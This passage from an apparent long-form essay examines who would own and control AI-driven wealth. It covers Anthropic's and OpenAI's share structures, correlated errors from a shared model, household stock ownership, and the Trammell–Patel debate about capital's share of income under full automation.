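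Nobody has observed the whole process, and competition could be weaker than assumed in the argument where governments regulate it. The claim that people who lose wages would also lose political power seems better supported than the claim that they could never reverse the loss. People who still had votes and legal title could use them, provided they noticed in time and officials still carried out their decisions.

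### Many owners relying on one model

Decisions can also become concentrated while ownership remains spread out. If 1,000 shops use agents that each have a 1% chance of setting badly wrong prices on a given day, an average of ten shops a day will have wrong prices. When the errors are independent, this happens to about ten shops every day, and the rest are barely affected. When all the agents run on one model and the same odd piece of news causes the error in every copy, all 1,000 shops have wrong prices on one day in 100, and none do on the other 99.

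Most real cases lie between these extremes. Let p be the chance of an error, N the number of shops, and ρ the correlation between any two shops' errors, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. The standard deviation of the share of shops in error is

√( p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ N] ).

With 1,000 shops and p at 1%, this is 0.3 percentage points if ρ is 0, and 3.2 points if ρ is only 0.1. Adding more shops reduces the second term in the brackets but not the first, so a million owners who share one model are hardly safer than a thousand who share one.

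Hadfield and Koh expect companies that copy the same agent to make correlated mistakes of this kind. They also describe a subtler effect on prices. When agents shop for people, their errors cancel out if they are independent and equally likely to go either way. But if the agents share a slight preference for one marketplace, the errors add up and money moves towards it, even though no buyer chose to favour it.

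A more accurate model can still make everyone worse off once everyone uses it. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), using two firms that hire from the same applicants. If both firms use one ranking, the same errors affect both choices, and the firm that chooses second gets the next applicant on the list. If each firm makes its own assessment, the second may spot someone the first overlooked. Each firm may still prefer the shared ranking because it is more accurate than the firm's own judgement. Thousands of independent owners could choose the same model for the same reason.

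## Who owns the AI companies and who controls the votes

When thousands of independent businesses choose the same model, it matters more who owns and who runs the company that makes it. The owners and the people in charge are often different. At Anthropic, the seven co-founders own about an eighth of the shares but cast just over half the votes on most matters. Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of the shares and have no votes.

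### Anthropic's five classes of share

A company can divide its shares into classes that carry different rights to profits and votes. Anthropic described five such classes in the prospectus it filed in October 2026.

| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
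| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, unless the law requires one |
| F | The co-founders' company, which has the only share | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the only share | None | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of any directors the trust doesn't choose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that Anthropic can issue any amount of new stock without diluting the Class F share. A majority of the seven co-founders decides how to cast that share's votes. Without a majority, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. The share disappears after the founders'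 company has had fewer than three of the co-founders in it for 90 days.

Chief executive Dario Amodei owned about 2% of Anthropic before the filing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, which cited The Information. The prospectus is consistent with that report. It lists about 240 million shares for each of the seven co-founders, out of roughly 13.2 billion outstanding after the offering, or 1.8% each and just under 13% together. Each co-founder's stake is 1.3% if the total is instead about 18 billion shares, the number implied by the widely quoted $1.5 trillion valuation at the offer price of $83. That total is presumably higher because it includes stock options and notes that investors haven't converted yet.

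Four co-founders who agree can therefore decide any general vote while holding about 7% of the outstanding shares between them. That stake will soon shrink, because each of the seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which would leave the seven with about 2.5% of the company. Lichtenberg reports that a co-founder can give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F share. If all seven did so, they would hold 0.25% of the company and still cast 50.1% of the votes.

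### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

The co-founders' vote decides only three of the seven directors, and the trust elects the other four. Anthropic designed the trust for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), they serve one-year terms, can renew them without limit, and choose their own successors by majority vote. The four current trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve.

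A board majority can normally dismiss a chief executive, so the trust formally has the strongest position in the company, but its power depends on keeping its seats filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant shortly before the listing. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive could break a tie.

Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the co-founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Outsiders can't easily check how this would work because the trust's founding agreement isn't public. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the law professor Kevin Frazier, who calls the arrangement a "gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character and notes that the founders helped select the first trustees.

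Stock-exchange rules add little protection. Because the trust elects a majority of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, notes that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Dario Amodei's sister, on its nominating committee. The trustees must notify this committee before they appoint a new trustee.

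The trust can remove the chief executive, which gives it some influence even if it never does so. Nothing above implies that the co-founders intend to override it. There is no public record yet of a serious disagreement between the trust and the co-founders, so nobody outside the company knows which would prevail.

### Suppliers that own shares

Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's outstanding stock and Google held 13.4% after Anthropic's IPO, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They had paid roughly $51 billion for stakes worth about $308 billion at the offer price. Google spent $10 billion of the $51 billion in a private sale alongside the offering. Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC also bought shares in that sale, which raised $26 billion.

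Amazon holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted all of them, but their terms allow conversion only while it owns no more than 12%. Amazon chose not to waive that limit for the offering.

All these shares are Class N. They become voting shares only if a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so Amazon can't vote its shares, but such a buyer could. The buyer would still split the same 49.9% with all other Class A holders.

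Amazon and Google have other ways to influence Anthropic. They rent it computing power, and they sell Claude to their own cloud customers and keep a fee. Sales through cloud marketplaces, including Microsoft's, made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that these sales let cloud companies see its prices and commercial terms, and that those companies could prioritize their own computing needs over Anthropic's. A shareholder with a vote but no contract has much less to bargain with. But Zinner points out that having such rights doesn't show that a supplier has used them to pressure the company.

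### OpenAI's profit cap and what replaced it

OpenAI began as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond the cap would go to the non-profit. OpenAI was planning for the possibility that advanced AI would produce so much wealth that ordinary shares in it would be worth far more than was needed to attract investors.

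A restructuring in October 2025 removed the cap. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. New shares issued since then may have diluted all of these stakes.

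Whether the foundation gained or lost depends on how much OpenAI is eventually worth. Suppose, for simplicity, that the old caps added up to $2 trillion (an invented figure) and that investors were to be paid in full before the foundation received anything. If OpenAI were worth $1.25 trillion, the foundation would have received nothing under the caps, while its 26% of the new company would be worth $325 billion. The two arrangements would give it the same amount if OpenAI were worth about $2.7 trillion. At $10 trillion, it would have received $8 trillion under the caps but only $2.6 trillion from its shares.

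The foundation therefore gave up most of its claim on extremely high profits in exchange for a larger share of ordinary ones. It also received the right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years, which returns part of what it gave up. But investors' returns are no longer capped, and the cap would have mattered most if a few AI companies came to earn much of the world's income.

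The foundation kept control because it can appoint and remove every director of the company, and its safety committee can stop a model's release. Microsoft held a slightly larger stake at the restructuring but has neither power. Stokel-Walker notes that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, which makes it harder for the foundation to act as an outside check, though the safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board.

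OpenAI's history is the best reason to doubt that those with formal control of a company always get their way. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. It had the legal right to, and the employees and investors who objected had no vote. Altman was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust and not a dispute over safety. The employees won because they could credibly threaten to leave. An AI company whose agents did most of its research might not have to take such a threat as seriously.

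### Stakes and votes compared

Meta and Alphabet used a more common arrangement, in which the founders' shares carry ten votes each. Alphabet also has a class of shares with no votes. The table's figures for both companies are approximate and come from their recent annual statements to shareholders. The figures for SpaceX come from a filing with the US communications regulator made before it bought xAI in February 2026. The purchase and the later listing will have changed them.

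| Company | Listed? | Holder | Economic stake | Formal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, November 2026 | Seven co-founders | 13% | 50.1% of the general vote, plus their Class A votes |
| Anthropic | | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects four of seven directors |
| Anthropic | | Amazon and Google | 28% | No votes |
| OpenAI | No | OpenAI Foundation | 26% | Appoints and removes all directors |
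| OpenAI | | Microsoft | 27% | Can't appoint directors |
| SpaceX, with xAI | Yes, June 2026 | Elon Musk | 42% | 79% of votes |
| Meta | Yes, 2012 | Mark Zuckerberg | 13% | 61% of votes |
| Alphabet | Yes, 2004 | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 11% | 52% of votes |

Musk is the exception in this group because he has a very large share of the income as well as the votes. At the other companies, most of the income from ownership goes to people and firms that can't outvote the party in control.

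Share classes with extra votes are becoming normal. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of American companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Investors haven't obviously suffered, since technology companies with several classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class fell slightly behind. These figures don't show that extra votes improve performance, because successful founders may be better placed to demand them.

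### What control is worth to a founder

Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described the separation of ownership and control in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They found that managers controlled 44% of the 200 largest American non-financial companies, because ownership was so widely spread that no shareholder had enough votes to matter. The shareholders could have united to replace the managers, but each had too little at stake to organise it. At Anthropic or Meta, the other shareholders couldn't outvote the founders even if they all agreed.

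A founder in this position can choose the strategy, refuse a takeover and appoint allies. Meta's virtual-reality division has lost more than $70 billion since 2020, and outside shareholders could do nothing except sell. Zuckerberg's share of those losses was about $9 billion.

But votes don't entitle a founder to a larger share of the profits. If Anthropic paid a $10 billion dividend, each co-founder would receive about $180 million, and Amazon, which has no vote, would receive about $1.5 billion. A founder who wanted more would have to get it another way, such as a generous salary or a contract with another company the founder owns.

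The smaller a founder's stake, the more tempting it is to spend the company's money for personal benefit. A founder who owns a fraction s of the company pays only s × C of anything that costs the company C, so the spending benefits the founder whenever it is worth more than s × C to them personally. If a project costs the company $100 million, a founder with half the shares benefits if it is worth more than $50 million to them, and a founder with 1.8% benefits if it is worth more than $1.8 million.

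The same arithmetic makes it cheap for founders to put safety ahead of profit, which is the reason Anthropic gives for its structure. If delaying a model cost the company $1 billion, each co-founder would bear about $18 million of the loss. Giving away most of their shares strengthens both effects. Outside shareholders have to trust the founders to spend the company's money on its mission and not on themselves.

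The law limits the worst abuses. In Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are registered, courts can examine whether a deal between a company and its controlling shareholder was fair. In 2024, a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's Tesla pay package, then worth about $56 billion, because the directors who approved it weren't sufficiently independent. The state's supreme court restored the package in December 2025. Earlier in 2025, Delaware made it easier for companies to avoid such a review by getting approval from independent directors or outside shareholders.

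Texas, where SpaceX is registered, has gone further since 2025 by letting listed companies stop shareholders who own less than 3% of the stock from suing on the company's behalf. At a company worth $1.5 trillion, a 3% stake is worth $45 billion. These lawsuits exist to examine deals like SpaceX's purchase of xAI, in which Musk was on both sides.

### Which households own the shares

Tracing a company's profits to individual people takes several steps, because most shares belong to funds, pension plans and other companies. In *Who's Left to Tax?* (2020), Steven Rosenthal and Theo Burke of the Tax Policy Center estimated that foreign investors held about 40% of American corporate stock, retirement accounts about 30%, and Americans' taxable accounts about a quarter.

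In the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances for 2022, 58% of American families owned stock, but only 21% owned any directly. The others held it through funds or retirement plans. Among families that owned stock, the median holding was about $52,000. Nearly every family in the top tenth by income owned some, compared with about a third of families in the bottom half.

Ownership by value is far more concentrated. According to the Federal Reserve, in 2025 the wealthiest 1% of households held about half of all directly owned stock and fund shares. The next 9% held about 37%, the next 40% about 12%, and the bottom half about 1%. If every household within each group held the same amount, the Gini coefficient would be 0.87. The real coefficient must be higher because holdings vary within each group. For comparison, the coefficient for American household income is about 0.49.

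These figures leave out shares held in workplace pension plans such as 401(k)s, which are spread more evenly. Including them would lower the coefficient, but ownership would probably still be concentrated, because many households have no retirement account either. The figures also leave out people outside the United States, most of whom own no shares in AI companies.

If an index fund put 1% of its money into Anthropic, a family with $52,000 in the fund would have $520 in the company. If Anthropic's share price then doubled, the family would gain $520 and each co-founder would gain about $20 billion.

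Owning shares through a fund also separates income from control, because the fund's manager normally votes the shares. *The Specter of the Giant Three* (Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst, 2019) found that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together cast about a quarter of the votes at large American companies. Their tens of millions of customers receive the returns, but the three firms decide how to vote. At a company like Anthropic, even those firms can't change the result of a vote.

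### How far a listing widens ownership

Two of the three big AI developers that planned to list in 2026 have done so. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI filed confidential IPO paperwork in June but said that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). By September, Sam Altman was calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI is trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had hoped for more, but investors were less interested than it expected (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

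In its record-breaking listing, Anthropic offered only about 7.4% of its outstanding shares. The company set aside up to a fifth of those for small investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). Small investors could therefore buy at most about 1.5% of the company at the offer price, less than each of its co-founders owns.

Investors who missed out on the offering had to buy on the market, where trading opened at $111.50. By the end of the next day the price had fallen to $88.91. A small investor who bought at the opening had lost a fifth of their money, while one who got shares in the offering had gained 7%.

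Ownership should keep spreading as early investors and employees sell. Index funds and retirement plans may buy some of those shares, as *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026) explains, so millions of people could become part-owners without doing anything. They will mostly be people who already have savings, because a listing doesn't give anyone the money to buy shares.

### Growth that happens before the listing

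*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that the fastest growth increasingly happens in private companies, which large investors can buy into and small ones mostly can't. By the time small investors can buy, much of the gain may be over. If AI makes capital more important and labour less so, unequal access to the best investments could become a major source of inequality, even among people who save equally diligently.

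American rules are part of the reason. A private company usually sells its shares only to "accredited" investors, which for individuals generally means having a net worth above $1 million, not counting their home, or earning more than $200,000 a year. Even people who qualify rarely get a chance to invest in a company as sought-after as Anthropic, which can raise billions from a few large funds.

Amazon was worth about $440 million when it listed in 1997, so anyone with a brokerage account could share in nearly all of its growth. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $1.5 trillion when it listed twenty months later, about 24 times as much. Early shareholders gained less because Anthropic issued many new shares in between. Another 24-fold rise would make the company worth more than $36 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year.

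Anthropic grew enormous unusually fast, and private investors now have enough money to fund that kind of growth. It was only five years old when it listed, which is not an unusually long time to stay private. Requiring companies to list after a certain number of years would therefore have done little for small investors in this case, while requiring them to list once they reached a certain value would have done more.

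The strongest counterweight is that listed companies own large parts of private ones. Shareholders in Amazon and in Alphabet, Google's parent, already had an indirect interest in Anthropic. Together the two companies hold 28% of it, nearly four times as much as the public offering sold. Microsoft's shareholders also have an indirect interest in OpenAI, whose shares small investors can't buy on a stock exchange. But each of these stakes is only part of a much larger business, so an Amazon shareholder mostly owns a share of shops, warehouses and data centres.

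Pension funds and university endowments also invest in private companies through venture funds, which brings some of the gains to teachers and students. A few funds now sell small investors shares in private AI companies directly, although their fees are far higher than an index fund's. The rules that limit who can invest in private companies also keep people out of bad investments. Most start-ups never become as valuable as Anthropic, and a family free to invest in any AI company in 2021 might well have chosen one that failed.

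Some of the shares belong to charities, which may spread the income more widely than any stock market would. The OpenAI Foundation holds a stake in OpenAI, and Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into its own Public Benefit Fund. The co-founders' pledges would add roughly $110 billion. People who own no stock could benefit from this money, but they would have no say in how the charities spend it.

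## Whether the largest fortunes and firms keep gaining share

Ownership of the AI companies is already concentrated, but it won't necessarily become more so. If a family's $520 of Anthropic shares and a co-founder's $20 billion grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that large fortunes tend to grow faster than small ones, so inequality rises with each generation until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that Piketty was wrong about the past but will be right about a future in which machines can do all the work.

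### Why accumulation has corrected itself

If the rich save more and buy more machines, and those machines still need workers, each new machine adds less than the last because there are fewer workers per machine. The return on capital falls, and wages rise because each worker has more equipment. Trammell and Patel compare capital owners to a few people who own all the wells in a desert. One owner who digs another well earns more, but if they all dig enough wells, water becomes so cheap that together they earn less than before.

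Economists call capital and labour gross complements if capital's share of income falls when there is more capital per worker, and gross substitutes if its share rises. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms switch between the two. It is below 1 for gross complements and above 1 for gross substitutes. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2.

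The table shows what happens in a standard model if capital starts with a third of all income and capital per worker doubles, with no change in technology.

| | Complements (elasticity 0.5) | Substitutes (elasticity 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | +20% | +30% |
| Return on each unit of capital | −64% | −20% |
| Capital owners' total income | −28% | +61% |
| Wages | +44% | +14% |
| Capital's share of income | Falls from 33% to 20% | Rises from 33% to 41% |

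In the first column, capital owners have twice as many machines but less income, like the well owners. If capital per worker grew a hundredfold, capital's share would fall to 0.5% if capital and labor were complements and rise to 83% if they were substitutes.

Trammell and Patel think the evidence clearly favours treating capital and labour as complements. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital doesn't easily replace labour in the American economy. In rich countries, capital's share of income has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%, although by one measure it has recently reached 44% in American business. It didn't collapse as capital grew, because most inventions saved labour, which let each worker use more machines.

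### What changes when machines can do all the work

If robots can do everything workers do, including building more robots, a shortage of workers no longer limits what capital can produce. The return on capital then stops falling as capital accumulates, and capital's share of income rises towards 100%. People might still work, perhaps for high wages, but wages would be a tiny part of all income.

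No industry has reached that point yet. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, one of the speakers points out that labour still adds a lot of value in the supply chains of highly automated products. When those supply chains are included, capital's share of the income from American computers and electronics has stayed near 50%.

When nearly all income comes from capital, income becomes at least as unequal as wealth. Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient of American wealth at 0.75, and they expect income inequality to exceed that. The poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly ordinary homes, which are of little use for building robot factories. Company shares would gain much more value, and they are far more unequally distributed than wealth as a whole. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini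 coefficient of income might reach 0.95, compared with the highest ever recorded for a country, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014.

Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to combine imported machines with plentiful labour. Some could sell natural resources instead, but these bring in only about 5% of world income.

Inequality would then stay constant if everyone saved the same proportion of their income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and had no unexpected losses. Trammell and Patel expect it to keep rising, because the rich save more and earn better returns.

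### How quickly a faster-growing fortune gains share

If an owner's wealth has an annual growth rate d higher than everyone else's, compounded continuously, the ratio of the owner's wealth to everyone else's combined is multiplied by e^(dt) after t years. An owner with 1% of all wealth starts at a ratio of 1/99. Owning half of all wealth means a ratio of 1, so e^(dt) must equal 99, which gives t ≈ 4.6 ÷ d.

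| Growth advantage per year | From 1% of all wealth to half | From 10% to half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 460 years | 220 years |
| 2 points | 230 years | 110 years |
| 5 points | 92 years | 44 years |
| 10 points | 46 years | 22 years |

A general rise in returns can widen the gap even if everyone keeps saving the same share of their income. When people live only on investments, their wealth grows at the return multiplied by the share of income they save. Suppose the return is 5%, the rich save 80% of their income and others save 40%. Their wealth then grows at 4% and 2% a year, a difference of 2 points. If automation raised the return to 25%, the same saving rates would produce a difference of 10 points, and the time for the rich to reach half of all wealth would drop from 230 years to 46.

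The largest fortunes have been gaining share. The World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* estimates that the richest 0.001% of people, fewer than 60,000, held almost 4% of the world's wealth in 1995 and hold just over 6% now. That implies their wealth grew about 1.4 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. If that gap persisted, they would own half of the world's wealth in about 190 years.

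But the richest 0.001% today are not the same people as in 1995, so this figure doesn't show how fast any one fortune grew. The total for a fixed band of wealth can also grow faster than the fortunes in it, because new people enter the band. Fortune (2026) reports that the combined wealth of people with between $5 million and $100 million has grown by 8.7% a year after inflation since 2000. If ten people with $4 million each gained 3% a year, they would all enter this band in the eighth year and add about $50 million to its total.

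### What keeps the advantage going and what ends it

Besides saving more, large investors can spread the cost of good advice over more money and buy into private companies. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% recently. They expect the trend to continue because outsiders find it hard to value a company whose main asset is secret technology.

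Investors also have to take the right amount of risk. Suppose an investor can repeatedly make a bet that has a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it. Staking 20% of the fortune each time makes it grow by about 2% a round in the long run, while staking 50% makes it shrink by about 3%, even though every bet is favourable. The 20% stake follows the Kelly rule, a formula for the stake that maximises long-run growth. Trammell and Patel point out that if everyone had the same opportunities and saved at the same rate, people who invested roughly by this rule would eventually own almost everything.

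Many things can make a fortune grow more slowly or disappear. The table gives the average reduction in the owner's annual advantage for some invented examples.

| What happens | Reduction in annual advantage |
|---|---|
| The owner spends an extra 2% of the fortune every year | 2.0 points |
| Two heirs divide it every 30 years | 2.3 points |
| The state taxes each inheritance at 40% | 1.7 points |
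| A failed investment wipes out half of it every 30 years | 2.3 points |
| New entrepreneurs add 1% a year to everyone else's wealth | 1.0 point |
| A government seizes half of it once a century | 0.7 points |

Together these would cancel an advantage of 10 points. An owner with an advantage of 2 points could lose it just by having two children and leaving half the fortune to each, although the family would still be as rich.

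Trammell and Patel think AI could weaken several of these checks. Families could use trusts to stop heirs from dividing or spending the money, and AI trustees might carry out a dead owner's instructions more reliably than people do. Owners might also live much longer. New entrepreneurs would no longer reduce the old fortunes' share if those entrepreneurs were AI systems owned by existing investors. Anyone who spent a fortune would be unable to earn it back by working.

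### How long top fortunes have lasted

Few of the richest American families stayed at the very top between 1850 and 1940. Kalsi and Ward (2025), in *The Gilded Age and Beyond*, used linked census records to follow tens of millions of Americans over that period. About 85% of those in the richest 0.1% were no longer there ten years later, and 93% of the grandchildren of men in the richest 1% were not in the richest 1% themselves.

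Having a rich grandfather still helped a great deal. The remaining 7% is seven times what chance would produce, and the figure was 13.5% for grandchildren of the richest 0.1%. Kalsi and Ward had to judge wealth from property values and live-in servants, so some families that seemed to drop out may only have moved to a smaller house. But better data from Norway show a similar pattern, with only 17% of the richest 1% still in that group decades later.

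The Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans shows similar turnover. In *The Forbes 400 Hall Of Fame*, Kilachand counted 36 people who were on both the first list, in 1982, and the 2012 list. According to Pulse, only two people appeared on every list through 2019. These counts exaggerate how quickly fortunes disappear, because a person who dies leaves the list even if a widow or child inherits everything.

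Fernholz and Hagler (2024), in *Rising Inequality and Declining Mobility in the Forbes 400*, avoided this problem by following families instead of individuals. Between 1985 and 2020, the 50 richest families' share of the total wealth on the Forbes 400 rose from about 35% to almost 55%, and fewer new families reached the top 50. The correlation between a family's rank and its rank five years later rose from about 0.55 to more than 0.7. This supports the view that top fortunes are becoming more stable, although Fernholz and Hagler note that the early lists may simply have been less accurate.

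Inherited fortunes mostly seem to fade slowly. *The enduring importance of family wealth* (Korom, Lutter and Beckert, 2017) found that heirs were more likely than self-made entrepreneurs to stay on the Forbes 400 list, but also more likely to slip gradually down it. The Waltons, who inherited much of Walmart, are an exception. By the figures in the Institute for Policy Studies' *Billionaire Bonanza 2018 Report* (2018), their wealth grew about 13% a year after inflation from 1982 to 2018. Such cases show that a big advantage can last for decades, but examples chosen in hindsight favor the families that succeeded.

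The historical record is good evidence against Piketty's account of the past, which Trammell and Patel also reject. It is weaker evidence against Trammell and Patel's forecast, because many old fortunes were overtaken by those of people who became rich by working or starting companies, and machines would do both under full automation.

### One company outgrowing the world economy

The same arithmetic applies to a company. Sacra estimates Anthropic's annualized revenue in October 2026 at $80 billion, about 0.06% of world output of $130 trillion. The table shows how long Anthropic would take to reach larger shares at various growth rates if the rest of the world economy grew by 5% a year in dollars.

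| Growth in Anthropic's revenue | Years to 1% of the total | Years to half |
|---|---|---|
| 12-fold a year, as in the year to the third quarter of 2026 | 1 | 3 |
| 47% a quarter, as in the third quarter of 2026 | 2 | 5 |
| Doubling every year | 4 | 11 |
| 30% a year | 13 | 35 |
| 10% a year | 60 | 159 |

No company today earns as much as 1% of world output, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, so even the middle column would be unprecedented.

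The early growth rates can't simply continue. Nolan's third-quarter report shows that Anthropic's growth slowed to 47% from 144% the quarter before. If the growth rate kept falling to a third of its previous level each quarter, revenue would level off at about $84 billion a year, barely above the October figure. That projection seems too pessimistic, but it uses the same accounts as the forecast of half the world economy in five years.

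Anthropic needed about $16 billion of new quarterly revenue to grow 12-fold from $1.4 billion a quarter. Growing 12-fold again would take another $187 billion a quarter. Customers would have to find that money, suppliers would have to build the chips and power stations, and rivals would have to leave most of the business to Anthropic. Revenue also overstates Anthropic's contribution to world output, because more than half of it pays for computing.

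A company that sells its AI also makes its customers richer, which limits how large a share of world output it can reach. If it keeps a fixed fraction of each dollar added to world output, its share approaches that fraction but never exceeds it, however fast the world grows. If it kept 2.2% of the gains, as Nordhaus estimated for innovators in general, its share would level off at 2.2%. To reach half of world output, it would have to keep more than half of all new income.

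People who think one company could outgrow the world therefore usually assume that it has a monopoly. 80,000 Hours describes a developer whose AI speeds up its own research until nobody else can compete. The developer could then earn trillions of dollars a year and design powerful new technologies itself. If it grew faster than everyone else for long enough, it would end up with more than 99% of resources. It might also be the first to claim resources in space, and perhaps nobody could take them away.

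80,000 Hours calls these routes speculative and says that outgrowing the world would probably take a very concerted effort. A company that kept the best AI for its own use would raise c, but it would still need land, energy and machines that other people own. Those owners could charge it high prices, and governments could tax it or break it up. So to outgrow the world, it would need control of most of a supply chain as well as a lead in AI, and governments would have to be unable or unwilling to stop it.

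### Demand for human work

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, disputes the claim that labour will lose its value. In *AI and the Human Condition* (January 2026), he argues that people will keep paying for human work because a human did it. He expects AI art to make human art more desirable, and most people to prefer a human lover to a robot. He also points out that 81% of Americans worked in farming in 1810 and only 1% did two centuries later, and that new jobs appeared that nobody had imagined.

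Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, shows that even a mild preference for human work could raise its share of spending as machines produce more. Suppose a person gets satisfaction of 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) from an amount K of machine-made goods, and 1 − e^(−L) from an amount L of human work. Satisfaction from each has a limit, which is ten times higher for machine-made goods. If L stays at 1 while K grows, an additional machine-made good eventually becomes worth almost nothing. Human work's share of spending then rises from 9% when K is 1 to 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10.

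But Trammell doesn't expect this to happen, because the example has only one kind of machine-made good and inventors keep creating new kinds. Coca-Cola Original had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has under a fifth today. Its competitors kept introducing new drinks rather than making more and more of a single one until people tired of it. Human work also takes time to enjoy, so a concert competes with whatever machines can offer that evening. And people may spend ever more on lawsuits, weapons, advertising and other contests where each side wants to outspend the other.

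Trammell seems right that wages would probably become a small share of income. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1% of the American economy today, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6% of the economy. Thompson could still be right that most people will find paid work, since wages can rise even as their share of income falls. But if a few stars earned most of what people spent on human performances, even a high labour share wouldn't help everyone else much.

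Thompson also asks why it would matter who owns the robots if they could satisfy every material need. One answer is that someone with no wages, savings or benefits can't buy even cheap food. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *Dos Capital*, though he thinks a very small tax would support everyone in a world that rich. He wouldn't mind other people owning galaxies if he had a long and comfortable life. He worries more that great wealth turns into political power.

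### Property rights and other hidden assumptions

Thompson finds it odd to imagine AI that can do anything but still obeys its owners under the property laws of 2025. He thinks it more likely that humans would lose control of such AI, or that abundance would change what people mean by property.

Mowshowitz develops this into a list of things that Trammell and Patel assume, often without saying so:

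- Humans survive and do well.
- Humans, and not AI systems, remain the main owners of capital.
- Humans keep making sensible decisions about investments, although AI systems understand them far better.
- Governments and courts respect property claims of any size indefinitely.

He accepts as "basic math" that wealth becomes ever more concentrated if all this holds and nobody redistributes much. But he doubts such a world could exist. If AI systems could own property, the ones seeking the highest return would end up with most of it. If they couldn't, people would find it hard to use them in business. He also cites Jan Kulveit's view that the human share of capital would fall towards zero. Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, expects rapid change to create new kinds of capital that AI systems would understand sooner than human investors.

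Trammell and Patel say they are working out what follows from Piketty's model if AI makes its main assumption true. Mowshowitz's objections therefore leave their reasoning intact but make it less useful as a forecast. His dilemma about AI ownership seems too stark, because agents already do business through accounts that belong to people and companies, as the trials by Andon Labs and others show. It is harder to say whether people would still really control those accounts, and Trammell and Patel say little about it.

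If property rights broke down, wealth wouldn't necessarily become more equal. A revolution or a powerful AI might transfer the old fortunes to a new small group.

### Whether returns can stay high enough

The economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share would reach 100%. Albrecht (2026), *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, describes two ways it could. Machines could become perfect substitutes for people, leaving humans without even a relative advantage at anything. Or capital could grow without limit while workers still earned something, until their wages were negligible by comparison.

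The second way requires the return on new capital to stay high forever, no matter how much capital accumulates. The return has to cover depreciation, the value that machines lose each year, and pay savers for waiting. Albrecht suggests that AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year, mostly because better models replace it. If savers want another 3%, new capital must earn at least 33%. When it earns less, people stop adding to the total, and capital's share might settle at 60% or 70%. Rapid progress makes AI better at replacing workers, but it also makes existing AI obsolete sooner, which raises the return that new capital needs.

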